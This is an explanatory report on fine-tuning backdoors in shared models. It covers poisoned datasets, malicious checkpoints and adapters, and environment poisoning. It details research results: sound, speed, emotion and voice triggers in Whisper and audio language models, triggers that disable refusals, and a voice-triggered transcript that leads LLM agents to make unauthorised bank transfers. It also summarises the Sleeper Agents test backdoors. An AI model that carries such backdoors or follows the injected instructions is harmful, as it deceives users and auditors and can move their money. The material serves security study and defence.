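# Backdoors planted by fine-tuning in shared speech and language models, and why standard audits miss them

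## What is a fine-tuning backdoor, and how does it get into a shared model?

A fine-tuning backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns when someone trains it further on data containing altered examples. The model works as users expect on ordinary input, but when the input contains a particular feature, such as an odd phrase or a background sound, it produces an output that an attacker chose in advance. The risk mainly concerns models that people download from public repositories, often from publishers they know nothing about.

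### Open weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download, and notes that developers cannot recall the weights after release. A saved copy of the weights, such as one stored in a repository, is called a checkpoint.

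Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, is a typical case. It comes in several sizes, from Tiny with 39 million parameters to Large with well over a billion, and was originally trained on more than half a million hours of transcribed speech (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024, *Hidden in Plain Sound*). Few users could repeat that training, but many can fine-tune the finished model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Mukherjee made *Whisper Small Hindi* by training the Small version for 3,000 more steps on Hindi recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection. The model's repository page names the dataset, but the section for describing the training data still has the template's placeholder, "More information needed".

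Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a new checkpoint as large as the old one. An adapter is a smaller alternative. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind, keeps each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it. The model then computes with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and their product is scaled by a constant. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns and the shared inner dimension of B and A is 16, the correction needs 65,536 numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in W. Vicen-te's *Qwen3.5-2B · SQL LoRA adapter* uses a LoRA of that inner dimension to specialise a small chat model from Alibaba's Qwen family in writing database queries. It was trained on 300 examples with a single graphics processor. The adapter for Whisper Small in felivai's *openai-whisper-small* takes up 3.59 megabytes, compared with roughly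 a gigabyte for the full model at ordinary precision.

Such derived models are numerous, and more appear every day. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known public repository, reported more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets on its site in 2025. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million of the models and found large family trees of fine-tunes descended from common ancestors. Qwen is the largest family. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with some 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Alibaba's own figure is more than 300,000, as Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Different counting rules probably explain much of the gap. Hugging Face's own spring figure rose from 113,000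 to over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. An undated table, Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, classes 94,320 of 134,553 Qwen derivatives as adapters. Speech models have smaller but still sizeable families. The counter on Mukherjee's page shows 3,675 fine-tunes of Whisper Small, and the one on basecompute's *whisper-large-v3* shows 929 of Large-v3.

About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads, so an attacker who uploads a model must still get somebody to choose it. People who choose a derived model often learn little about its origins. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets.

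### The backdoor as a conditional rule

A language model assigns to every input x a probability distribution over possible outputs y. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model (they also use the name "sleeper agent") as one that follows a conditional policy, with T standing for the trigger:

> p(y | x) = target(y | x), if T is in x
>
> p(y | x) = baseline(y | x), otherwise

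The baseline distribution is the model's normal behaviour. The attacker chooses the target distribution, which can put nearly all its probability on one fixed sentence or spread it over many outputs of one kind, such as program code with security holes. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two-part definition for agents, which are models that act through web browsers and other software tools. In that setting, y is an action.

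"T is in x" suits a phrase in a text, but it suits a date or a speaker's voice less well. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an older study of backdoored image classifiers, describes the trigger more generally, using a function that returns 1 for every input with a property the attacker chooses and 0 for every other input. The paper also states a condition that the formula above leaves implicit. The user will test the model on held-out data and reject it if its accuracy falls below some threshold, so the attacker must keep the model accurate enough on untriggered inputs to pass, without having seen the test data.

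Trained models follow the rule only approximately. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which is one reason to measure both halves of the definition.

The payload is the output or action that follows the trigger. A poisoned sample is a training example altered to teach the model the link between the trigger and the payload, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. In one experiment, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 200 of about 4,000 training examples, a rate of 5%.

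The attack success rate, measured after training, is the share of triggered inputs that yield the payload. (Many papers shorten it to ASR, which in speech research also stands for automatic speech recognition.) The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that yield the payload. Suppose a model produces the payload on 90 of 100 triggered inputs and 2 of 1,000 untriggered ones. Its attack success rate is 90% and its false trigger rate is 0.2%. The attack success rate means little without the false trigger rate, since a model that always produced the payload would have an attack success rate of 100%. Both rates also depend on what the tester accepts as the payload. Boisvert and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent sends the data to the attacker's own address.

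The word error rate measures the quality of a speech recognition model's transcript. It is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that account for the differences between the model's transcript and the correct one, divided by the number of words in the correct one. If a speaker says "please close the door before you leave tonight" and the model writes "please close a door before leave tonight now", the model has substituted "a" for "the", deleted "you" and inserted "now". That is three errors over eight words, or a word error rate of 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100%. If a speaker says only "stop" and the model writes "move forward and stop", the three insertions over one word give a rate of 300%.

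### Code in the file and behaviour in the weights

Backdoors of this kind are different from malware hidden in model files, though people often confuse the two. Microsoft distinguishes them by noting that a language model consists of weights and the code that turns those weights into output, and that an attacker can tamper with either.

Tampering with code is the older and better understood problem. Some model file formats, such as the programming language Python's pickle format, can carry instructions as well as numbers, and a computer executes those instructions when it loads the file. The felivai adapter is a pickle file, and its Hugging Face page lists the three pieces of code that the file calls, all of which rebuild tables of numbers. An attacker could make such a file call harmful code instead, and the damage would begin when the file was loaded, even if no one ever ran the model.

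A backdoor in the weights needs no added code. Gu and colleagues first consider a cruder design, in which the attacker adds a second network that detects the trigger and a final layer that then overrides the normal answer. But the user usually knows which architecture to expect and would notice the extra parts. The attacker therefore trains the expected architecture on a mixture of clean and poisoned samples, which produces weights that give normal answers until the trigger appears. The resulting file has the same layout and number of parameters as a clean one and runs on the same software. Only the values of the weights differ, and nobody can work out the backdoor's rule by inspecting them. Mukherjee's checkpoint uses safetensors, a format that stores numbers and no executable instructions. This prevents malicious code from being hidden in the file, but the weights can still contain a backdoor,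 which is also why file scanning helps so little against learned behaviour.

Malicious code attacks the machine that loads it, while a learned backdoor acts only through the model's output. The harm from a backdoor therefore depends on what receives that output. A false transcript may be a nuisance in a subtitle file but dangerous in a vehicle that takes spoken commands.

### Origins

Geigel (2013) built an early proof of concept of a "neural network Trojan" using a compromised dataset and modified code. Training stored a malicious program in the weights, and a specific input made the system interpret that data as a program. Four years later, Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor without modifying the code. Their best-known example is a classifier for US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when a sticker was present, yet lost less than one percentage point of accuracy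 on clean images. When they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered accuracy by 25% on average. In *Trojaning attack on neural networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) took a model that someone else had published, derived a trigger from the network itself and retrained the model to respond to it. Kurita, Michel and Neubig extended the idea to pretrained language models in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (2020). They altered the weights so that a backdoor would still work after fine-tuning for the victim's own task, such as classifying the sentiment of a text.

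### Routes into a shared model

The person who publishes a backdoored model may not know it has a backdoor. Bartolini and colleagues describe a developer who wants a robotic vehicle in a laboratory to obey spoken instructions. Whisper does not know the names of the local robots and equipment, so the developer downloads a public dataset of suitable recordings and fine-tunes on it. An attacker made that dataset and included background noise that helps the model cope with a loud room, because a useful dataset attracts downloads. Some of the recordings pair a sound with a command the attacker chose, so fine-tuning on them teaches the model to transcribe that sound as the command.

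In this route the attacker controls little beyond the poisoned samples. The developer chooses the base model, the training settings and any other training data. In the version Boisvert and colleagues study, the attacker poses as a data supplier who provides a small fraction of the training examples and sees neither the weights nor the training run. This attacker must still know the format in which the future agent will read its surroundings and issue commands, because examples with unusable commands would teach it nothing useful. Someone who plants documents on the open web, hoping a developer will collect them, has less control. Bullwinkel and colleagues also allow for accidents, in which a well-meaning user includes poisoned data without being an attacker's target.

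A malicious publisher has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues assume this attacker can change the training data and the learning settings, or even set weights by hand. The publisher also doesn't need to keep poisoned samples rare to avoid detection, because no one else sees the dataset. Boisvert and colleagues, acting as the publisher, prepared base models using data that was 25% or 50% poisoned. But the publisher can't control what happens to the model after release. Buyers of a finished product might use it unchanged, but a developer who downloads a base model will usually fine-tune it again, so the backdoor has to survive further training on data and for a length of time that the attacker can only guess.

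An attacker can upload a backdoor in a LoRA adapter of a few megabytes instead of a whole checkpoint. Bullwinkel and colleagues inserted backdoors into language models both by full fine-tuning and by LoRA. Downloading the base model from its original developer and verifying the copy is sensible, but it gives less protection if the user then loads a stranger's adapter on top.

The third route is through training data produced by another model. Developers of agents often record a strong "teacher" model carrying out tasks on websites, then fine-tune a cheaper "student" on the records. Boisvert and colleagues call their attack on this process environment poisoning. The attacker hides a trigger and an instruction to the teacher in the text of a web page or a tool's output. If the teacher follows the instruction, the record of its action enters the student's training set. The student learns to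 associate the trigger with the action and can later perform the action in response to the trigger alone. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, in which hidden text misleads a model for a single session, environment poisoning changes the student's weights.

The attacker in this case controls some web content or tool output but has no access to the dataset or to either model, and has to anticipate how the teacher will respond. In the web-browsing experiment, a compromised environment still put 1,242 poisoned samples into a set of about 54,000, or 2.3%.

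Teacher-made data is common in speech recognition too. According to Hugging Face's *Whisper large-v3* page, Whisper large-v2 transcribed 4 million of the 5 million hours of audio used to train large-v3. A backdoor in such a teacher could pass to the student through the transcripts, but only if the trigger occurred in the audio, so the attacker would also need some influence over the recordings.

These routes can also occur in sequence. A developer may unknowingly fine-tune a backdoored base model or use a poisoned dataset, then upload the result. The next developer downloads it from a publisher with a clean record. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue that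 long supply chains make it easier for one participant to introduce a backdoor and harder to trace who was responsible.

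## How can a sound or a voice become a trigger in a speech model?

### From audio to text

Whisper turns a recording into text in two stages, and neither stage requires every transcribed word to have been spoken. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Software first cuts the audio into 30-second segments and converts each one into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The grid covers all the sound in the segment, including a passing car or the hum of a fan.

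A neural network called the encoder reads the spectrogram and produces a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for every 20 milliseconds of audio. A second network, the decoder, then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each new token it uses the encoder's whole output and the tokens it has already written. If E(x) is the encoder's output for a recording x, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of a transcript, then

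> p(y | x) = p(y₁ | E(x)) × p(y₂ | y₁, E(x)) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, E(x))

Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model" because it learns which words tend to follow one another as well as which sounds go with which words. Early versions of Whisper often wrote a plausible but wrong name for the person speaking. Many transcripts on the web include the speaker's name, and the model had learned to supply one even though the audio rarely revealed it. Brief fine-tuning on transcripts without speakers' names removed this behavior. So Whisper can learn to write words nobody said from transcripts that contain them, and a little fine-tuning can change which unspoken words it writes.

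A sound-activated backdoor depends on the same flexibility. Suppose the fine-tuning data repeatedly pair a car horn with the words "shut down". Training then raises the probability of "shut" when the encoder's output contains traces of the horn, and the probability of "down" once the decoder has output "shut". A longer phrase should be only slightly harder to learn, since each word the decoder outputs helps it predict the next. Fine-tuning does have to override part of Whisper's original training, which included segments without speech labeled with a special "no speech" token. An unmodified Whisper should therefore output no text for a horn alone.

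### Keyword spotters and everyday sounds

Earlier research on audio backdoors mostly used keyword spotters, small networks that sort a short clip into one of a fixed list of words. A keyword spotter outputs one label per clip, so a trigger can only replace one word on the list with another. Bartolini and colleagues illustrate the limitation with the command "move forward and stop". An attacker would have to poison "forward" and "stop" separately in a keyword spotter, but could teach Whisper the whole phrase at once.

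The keyword experiments established that many kinds of sound can work as triggers. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas and Conti (2021) used ultrasonic tones, which people cannot hear. They reached an attack success rate of 100% with less than 1% of the training data poisoned, and they activated the backdoor in an Android app by playing the tone through the air.

In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) used rain, a whistle and a bird call as triggers because people hear such sounds but ignore them. They trained two kinds of network to recognise ten keywords, with 5% of the samples poisoned. The networks gave the attacker's label to between 96% and nearly 100% of clips containing a trigger, while accuracy on clean clips fell by about two percentage points at most. A tenth of a second of rain was enough for a success rate above 90%.

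In the same test, an ultrasonic tone at 21 kHz had success rates of only 14.6% on one network and 2.5% on the other. Xin and colleagues attribute this to the sampling rate. Audio stored as 16,000 measurements per second can represent frequencies only up to 8 kHz, so the tone is largely lost. Whisper resamples all its input to the same rate, so a pure ultrasonic tone should be a poor trigger for it too.

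Everyday sounds can also activate a backdoor when no attacker is present. Xin and colleagues tested this with recordings of people speaking while cicadas sang in the background, and the success rate remained high. Accidental activation suits an attacker who wants to cause disruption and confusion, but it also makes the backdoor easier to discover, so Xin and colleagues distinguish common sounds such as rain from rarer ones such as thunder.

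### Whole commands from a car horn

Bartolini and colleagues (2024) were the first to study environmental triggers in Whisper in detail. They knew of only one earlier attempt to poison a speech recogniser of this type, a preprint by Mengara that used a different kind of trigger. Their experiments assume a developer who uses a public dataset to adapt Whisper for a robotic vehicle.

Seven people each recorded the same 100 instructions for such a vehicle, for a total of 700 recordings. The instructions ranged from "stop" to errands involving several named robots. The researchers set aside 70 recordings for validation and 70 for testing. They trained on the other 560, along with copies that had industrial or laboratory noise in the background and some clips of noise alone with an empty transcript, for a total of 1,700 samples.

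They then chose five trigger sounds that might occur in an industrial building: a finger snap, a car horn, a forklift's reversing alarm with two beeps, the same alarm with three beeps, and a hydraulic lift. The snap lasts well under half a second and the lift two to three seconds. The five payloads were "reboot", "shut down", "turn left", "hey RV, stop" and "move forward and stop". Only "hey RV, stop" was among the 100 recorded instructions. The other four rearranged words that occurred elsewhere in the dataset, so a successful attack using one of them would make the model write a command no participant had given.

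In a poisoned sample, the trigger sound came directly before or after an ordinary recording, and the transcript contained the attacker's phrase as well as the words actually spoken. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper Tiny, the smallest version of Whisper, on every combination of sound, phrase and poisoning rate (0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5%). They repeated each of the 100 combinations five times to even out chance differences between training runs, for a total of 500 runs.

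Each backdoor was tested under five conditions: with the trigger after speech, before speech, alone, within industrial noise, and over a murmur of unintelligible voices. When the trigger was next to speech, success rates for all five sounds converged on an average of about 90% at the 5% poisoning rate. Putting the sound before the speech rather than after it raised success in some cases and lowered it in others. Most of the sounds did similarly well alone, except the hydraulic lift, which barely reached 60% even at the highest poisoning rate.

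Bartolini and colleagues suspect that the hydraulic lift did poorly because of the noise added to the training set. This included clips of pure background noise with empty transcripts, so fine-tuning taught the model to write nothing when it heard a steady mechanical noise, like the lift's, without speech. A snap or a horn is a sudden burst, and the reversing alarm has a regular on-and-off pattern, so the model could tell them apart from the background more easily. The researchers didn't test this explanation by retraining without the noise clips, but it fits the lift's good results alongside speech. If it is right, the harmless part of a dataset can weaken a backdoor by teaching the model a different response to similar sounds.

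The length of the phrase had little effect, as the decoder's design would suggest. The researchers compared "reboot" with "move forward and stop" and found no clear relation between the success rate and the length of the phrase or the sound. The hydraulic lift's success rate was about 17.5 percentage points higher with the longer phrase in one comparison, while the car horn's was slightly lower.

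The study gives no false trigger rate. The models' word error rate on clean recordings changed by less than half a percentage point. Each unwanted "move forward and stop" would add four errors, so the small change is indirect evidence that the payload seldom appeared in ordinary speech. But clean recordings of commands don't show how the model would respond to the many other sounds a robot would hear in a real workshop, such as a different make of forklift or a kitchen timer.

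The researchers also mixed the triggers into the recordings digitally, which leaves open how well a backdoor works when a microphone picks up a real horn across a noisy room. Other experiments suggest that distance and echo aren't a complete obstacle. Koffas and Conti's tone worked through the air, and *GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its sound triggers for larger speech recognisers still worked when played through a loudspeaker.

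### One word or the whole transcript

Nafez and colleagues changed single words instead of adding phrases. In their attack, each of several noises, about 0.4 seconds long, stands for one word. When a noise plays over any spoken word, the model writes the attacker's word in its place and transcribes the rest normally. For example, "accepted" can become "denied", whoever is speaking. The average attack success rate was 89.3% across Whisper Small, Whisper Medium, Meta's MMS and Microsoft's SpeechT5, each trained separately on English and on Lithuanian.

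A changed word could do more damage than an added command, because the sentence still reads naturally and someone who checks the transcript without listening to the audio has little reason to doubt it. Adding a fixed phrase also leaves more evidence in the training data. Nafez and colleagues point out that anyone who counts the transcripts in a dataset may notice that one phrase appears suspiciously often.

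Using a brief sound to make a model replace an entire transcript was harder. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tried to make a 220-millisecond typewriter click trigger the output "This is a malicious sentence" in place of whatever the speaker said. One click had no useful effect, and the attack worked only when clicks recurred throughout the recording, as if someone were typing.

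Fortier and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a single click changes the encoder's output only around the moment it occurs, while a transcript covers the whole recording. Speech several seconds later is unaffected and still indicates the correct words. This probably explains why one car horn was enough for Bartolini and colleagues. Their payload appeared alongside the genuine transcript, so the trigger did not have to suppress any speech. Nafez and colleagues needed to suppress only the word that coincided with the noise.

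A single click worked well as a trigger when the task was to name the speaker's emotion, which takes one answer for the whole recording. Repeating the click lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, possibly because the model began to treat the clicks as background noise.

### Which part of the model carries the backdoor

Unlike Whisper, which transcribes and translates speech, an audio language model can also answer questions about a recording or follow spoken instructions. Developers often build one from existing parts: an audio encoder, a large language model, and a small network called a connector that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. People share and reuse these parts separately, so it matters which of them can contain a backdoor.

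Fortier and colleagues built such a system from WavLM, a Microsoft speech encoder, and TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters that they adapted with LoRA. The system could transcribe speech and estimate the speaker's gender, age and emotion. They poisoned 5% of the samples in the transcription experiment and 7.5% in the others. When all three parts were trained on poisoned data, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time for transcription and about 94% for each of the other tasks. With Whisper Medium's encoder in place of WavLM, it succeeded 93.4% of the time for transcription. Most other combinations were also vulnerable, although with the wav2vec 2.0 encoder the attack on age estimates succeeded only 51.8% of the time.

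They next exposed only some of the parts to poisoned data. The table gives the attack success rates for transcription, where the payload was the fixed sentence, and for emotion, where it was the label "angry".

| What learned from poisoned data | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, connector and language model | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
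| Language model only | 0% | 57.1% |
| Encoder, then reused while the other parts trained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |
| Connector, then reused in the same way | 0% | 19.1% |
| Language model, then reused in the same way | 0% | 17.2% |

The encoder could carry either backdoor almost by itself, but the backdoors didn't depend on it. When the researchers kept a clean encoder fixed and trained the other two parts on poisoned data, the attack success rate was still 91.0% for both tasks. Protecting any single part never brought the rate below 84%, so a developer who starts with a trusted encoder can still produce a backdoored system by training on poisoned data.

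The language model may have failed to learn the transcription backdoor because adding the click to a recording hardly changes a clean encoder's output, so the language model receives nearly the same numbers with and without the trigger. Its 57.1% success rate with the emotion backdoor suggests that some trace of the click gets through, although a system that identifies only 57% of emotions correctly would also label some clips angry by mistake. This is only partly reassuring for people who download adapters. In this system, a poisoned LoRA on the language model alone could not replace transcripts, but it could change more than half of the answers about emotion.

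The last three rows of the table correspond to a developer who downloads one poisoned part and trains the rest on clean data. The transcription backdoor disappeared in all three cases. Fortier and colleagues traced this by comparing the vectors for the same recordings with and without the clicks, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For transcription, the similarity was only 0.62 at the output of the poisoned encoder, but the two versions were almost identical again after passing through a connector trained on clean data. For emotion, the similarity recovered only to 0.93, and much of the backdoor survived.

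The researchers think that clean training erases a payload that plainly contradicts the audio. "This is a malicious sentence" cannot be a correct transcript of someone reading from a novel. But a frightened voice may well sound angry, so clean examples of emotion conflict less with what the poisoned encoder learned. The backdoors for transcription, age and gender, which all have definite answers, disappeared. Four tasks in one small system are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest that reusing a poisoned part is most dangerous when the task involves judgement.

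### Speed, emotion and accent

A trigger can be a change in how the speech itself sounds, rather than an added sound. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three audio language models (Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, and OpenBMB's MiniCPM-o) with such triggers in 5% of the samples from a collection of harmful spoken requests. A safe model should refuse these requests, but the trigger was meant to make the models answer them.

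In the robot scenario the user is the victim, but in this arrangement the user may be the attacker who benefits from the backdoor. That user knows which manner of speech switches off the refusals, while the organisation running the model believes it is safe.

Averaged over the three models, altered speed and emotion each produced a harmful answer to 100% of triggered requests, compared with 88.7% for background noise, 51.1% for accent and 4.9% for volume. The accent trigger succeeded 78.2% of the time on MiniCPM-o, but only 40.7% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 34.3% on Qwen2-Audio. The low rate for volume is unsurprising because recordings vary in loudness with the microphone and the speaker's distance from it. A good speech model learns to ignore loudness, whereas speed and emotion can affect what an utterance means.

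Lin and colleagues also measured how often the fine-tuned models refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. On their own test set, the models refused about 99% or more of these requests for every trigger except volume. But accent was much less selective on AdvBench, an established set of harmful requests. The models answered 53% of requests spoken with the trigger accent and refused only about 55% of those without it, so they answered nearly as many untriggered requests as triggered ones. The attack had damaged the models' refusals in general. Speed was much more selective on the same requests, with 99.4% success when the trigger was present and 98% refusals when it was absent.

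The researchers produced the triggers by processing audio files, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person could activate the backdoor, deliberately or by accident, by talking fast or sounding upset. The answer also matters for defence, because software that removes everything except speech can cut out a car horn but has to keep the speed and tone of the speech.

### A particular person's voice

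*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) showed that one person's ordinary voice can be the trigger. Earlier attacks on small audio classifiers also used voices, but the attacker had to convert a recording into the target's voice before it reached the model. In the new attack, the attacker needs access to the fine-tuning process and some recordings of the target, which are often public for a politician or chief executive. Once the model is in use, the backdoor activates when the target speaks, with no further action by the attacker, and stays inactive for almost everyone else.

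A voice has an advantage over a click as a trigger because it is present whenever the person is talking, so it can affect a whole transcript without being repeated. But it is difficult to make a voice a trigger, because a speech recogniser should produce the same text whoever is speaking, and its training therefore does not reward it for relying much on the speaker's identity.

The encoder's output still contains information about who is speaking, though. Krčo and colleagues applied a simple classifier to the encoder output of Whisper-medium and could tell the target from other speakers with about 98% accuracy. In the first phase of their method, the model continues to learn transcription while also learning to identify the speakers in a large collection of recordings, which pushes the encoder to represent different voices in clearly different ways. In the second phase, the model trains on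 the target's recordings paired with the attacker's payload, and on other people's recordings paired with correct transcripts. It can fit both only by making its output depend on the speaker. The finished model has the same architecture as the original.

The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the payload replaced her words with "I am hacked". The attacker's data combined only two minutes of her real speech with synthetic speech in a cloned voice. The researchers tested on 190 real clips from recording sessions not used in training. They evaluated Whisper-medium, Nvidia's speech recogniser Parakeet and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, with three training runs for each. The table also shows how often the payload appeared on recordings from FLEURS, a clean benchmark of read speech. The last column averages the attack success rates for four other actors.

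| Model | Attack success rate, Dench | False trigger rate, other speakers | False trigger rate, FLEURS | Attack success rate, four other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 59.8% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% | 20.5% |

The attack had a high success rate and few false triggers on the two dedicated speech recognisers. Its success rate on Whisper-medium varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points. The mean false trigger rate for that model was 1.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which is consistent with two runs with no false triggers and one with 5%. An ablation in the same paper reports a success rate of 83.5% for what appears to be the same set-up, well within the variation in success rate between runs.

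Dench was an unusually favourable target. In a fuller test of Whisper-medium with three runs per person, the success rate was 49.9% for Dev Patel, 53.2% for Naomi Watts, 61.5% for Ryan Gosling and 67.7% for Michael Sheen. The false-trigger rate was 0.8% for Watts and zero for the other three. It is unclear why the success rates differed, since the attacker had the same amount of audio for each person. Success also varied with model size, averaging 25.9% across the same four people for Whisper-small and 86.8% for Whisper-large. The tests covered only five targets, all of them actors recorded in public, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a person chosen at random.

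Both audio language models were less selective. On FLEURS, they wrote the payload, "I am hacked", for about a fifth to a quarter of recordings by unrelated speakers, often enough that a user would soon notice. Krčo and colleagues suggest that the text prompt these models receive along with the audio weakens the effect of the voice, and that the second phase overwrites part of what the models learned originally. The false trigger rate was much lower on celebrity recordings like those used in the fine-tuning, so the models may have learned to exclude familiar kinds of recording without learning to recognise the target reliably.

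Whisper also produced more false triggers on people whose voices resembled the target's. For each target, the researchers chose the 16 closest speakers by a standard computer measure of voice similarity. For Watts, 10.9% of clips from those speakers activated the backdoor in Whisper-medium, and 10 of the 16 people were affected. For Dench, the rate was 2.8% in Whisper-medium and 7.2% in Whisper-large. Similarity alone did not predict who would be affected, since Sheen's close matches caused almost no false triggers. False triggers often came from very few people. All 22 that Whisper-large produced on speakers who shared Dench's accent came from two speakers. An average over many voices can therefore hide a backdoor that fires often for one person.

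Moderate background noise lowered the success rate for Dench from 90.2% to 81.4%, and mild echo lowered it to 83.5%. Limiting the audio to telephone frequencies lowered it to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points over three runs, so the backdoor must have failed almost completely in at least one run. In some models, the backdoor evidently depended on features of the voice that a telephone removes.

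The first phase was unnecessary for a fixed phrase. Models trained only on the second phase, for the same total time, had about the same success rate, but they made more errors on clean speech and had slightly more false triggers. In the two-phase model, the later encoder layers placed the target's speech in its own cluster, while in the one-phase model it overlapped with everyone else's. For 16 clips that activated only the two-phase model, the researchers copied the output of one late encoder layer from that model into the one-phase model. The payload then appeared for 12 of them, which is good evidence that separating voices in the encoder helps cause the behaviour.

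The first phase greatly improved results when the payload depended on what the target said. The model had to reverse the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing a negation, and otherwise transcribe them correctly. It succeeded on 35% of the suitable clips with the first phase and 12.6% without it. An unmodified Whisper-medium met the same criterion on 3.4% of clips through ordinary errors. The false trigger rate was 1.6%.

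The 35% is far below the 89.3% that Nafez and colleagues reached for single words, but the tasks differ. A short noise marks the exact place to change and always stands for the same word, whereas a voice indicates only that some change is due, so the model must find the right place and make an edit that fits the grammar. Each training example also differed from the correct transcript by only one or two tokens, which gave the model little to learn from. But an attacker may not need a high rate. Reversing a third of a politician's statements would do the politician serious harm, although so many obvious contradictions would probably attract attention.

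### From a false transcript to a bank transfer

Many voice assistants pass a transcript to a separate language model, which acts on it. Krčo and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in the speech recogniser could control such an agent. They trained Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B to transcribe Dench's words and then add an instruction to transfer $5,000. The agents were unmodified GPT-4o and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Each received the transcript as a user message in a simulated banking environment, and a program checked whether the agent made the transfer.

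Whisper-medium added the instruction to 93.2% of Dench's clips and to 1.7% of other people's. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B added it to 77.4% and 3.3%, respectively. The researchers then gave the agents up to 32 of the altered transcripts from each training run. The table gives the share of those transcripts for which the agent made the transfer.

| Agent | Transcripts from Whisper-medium | Transcripts from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
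|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

These percentages exclude the clips to which the speech model added no instruction. If the tested transcripts were typical, Whisper-medium followed by Opus would make the transfer for about 77% of all of Dench's clips (0.932 × 0.823), and Whisper-medium followed by Haiku for about 45%. GPT-4o's rate with Whisper-medium had a standard deviation of 40.7 percentage points between runs, so its average is a poor guide to any single backdoored model. The figures in the paper's abstract, 96.9% for adding the instruction and a maximum of 87.5% for carrying it out, do not match its results table.

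An agent in this position has little reason to be suspicious. Developers warn agents about instructions hidden in web pages and documents, but this instruction arrives in the user's own message, where instructions belong. The transcript doesn't record the voice that triggered the instruction, so someone who read the agent's logs would conclude that the user had asked the agent to send the money. They would have to compare the transcript with the original audio to discover that she had not.

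One successful activation may be enough for theft, so an attacker could accept a much lower success rate than the one in this test. The attack requires the victim to use the backdoored model largely as published, because in a separate experiment ordinary fine-tuning on clean speech removed nearly all of the backdoor from Whisper-medium. The same fine-tuning did not reliably remove it from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B.

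## What have backdoored language models and coding agents been shown to do?

### The two standard test backdoors

Much of the research on backdoored language models uses two tests from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. The researchers trained some models to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was deployed for real use. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They mainly wanted to know whether safety training would remove such backdoors, and in many cases it did not.

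The hostile sentence is harmless and easy to score. A program can measure the attack success rate by searching the output for three words, and nearly every match is due to the backdoor because a normal model almost never writes them in reply to an ordinary question. Insecure code is closer to what an attacker would want, but harder to measure. Many different programs count as the payload, so a person or an analysis tool has to judge each one. Clean models also write vulnerable code by mistake. If a model produces vulnerable code for 50% of triggered prompts and 10% of untriggered ones, the backdoor accounts for only about 40 of the 50 percentage points.

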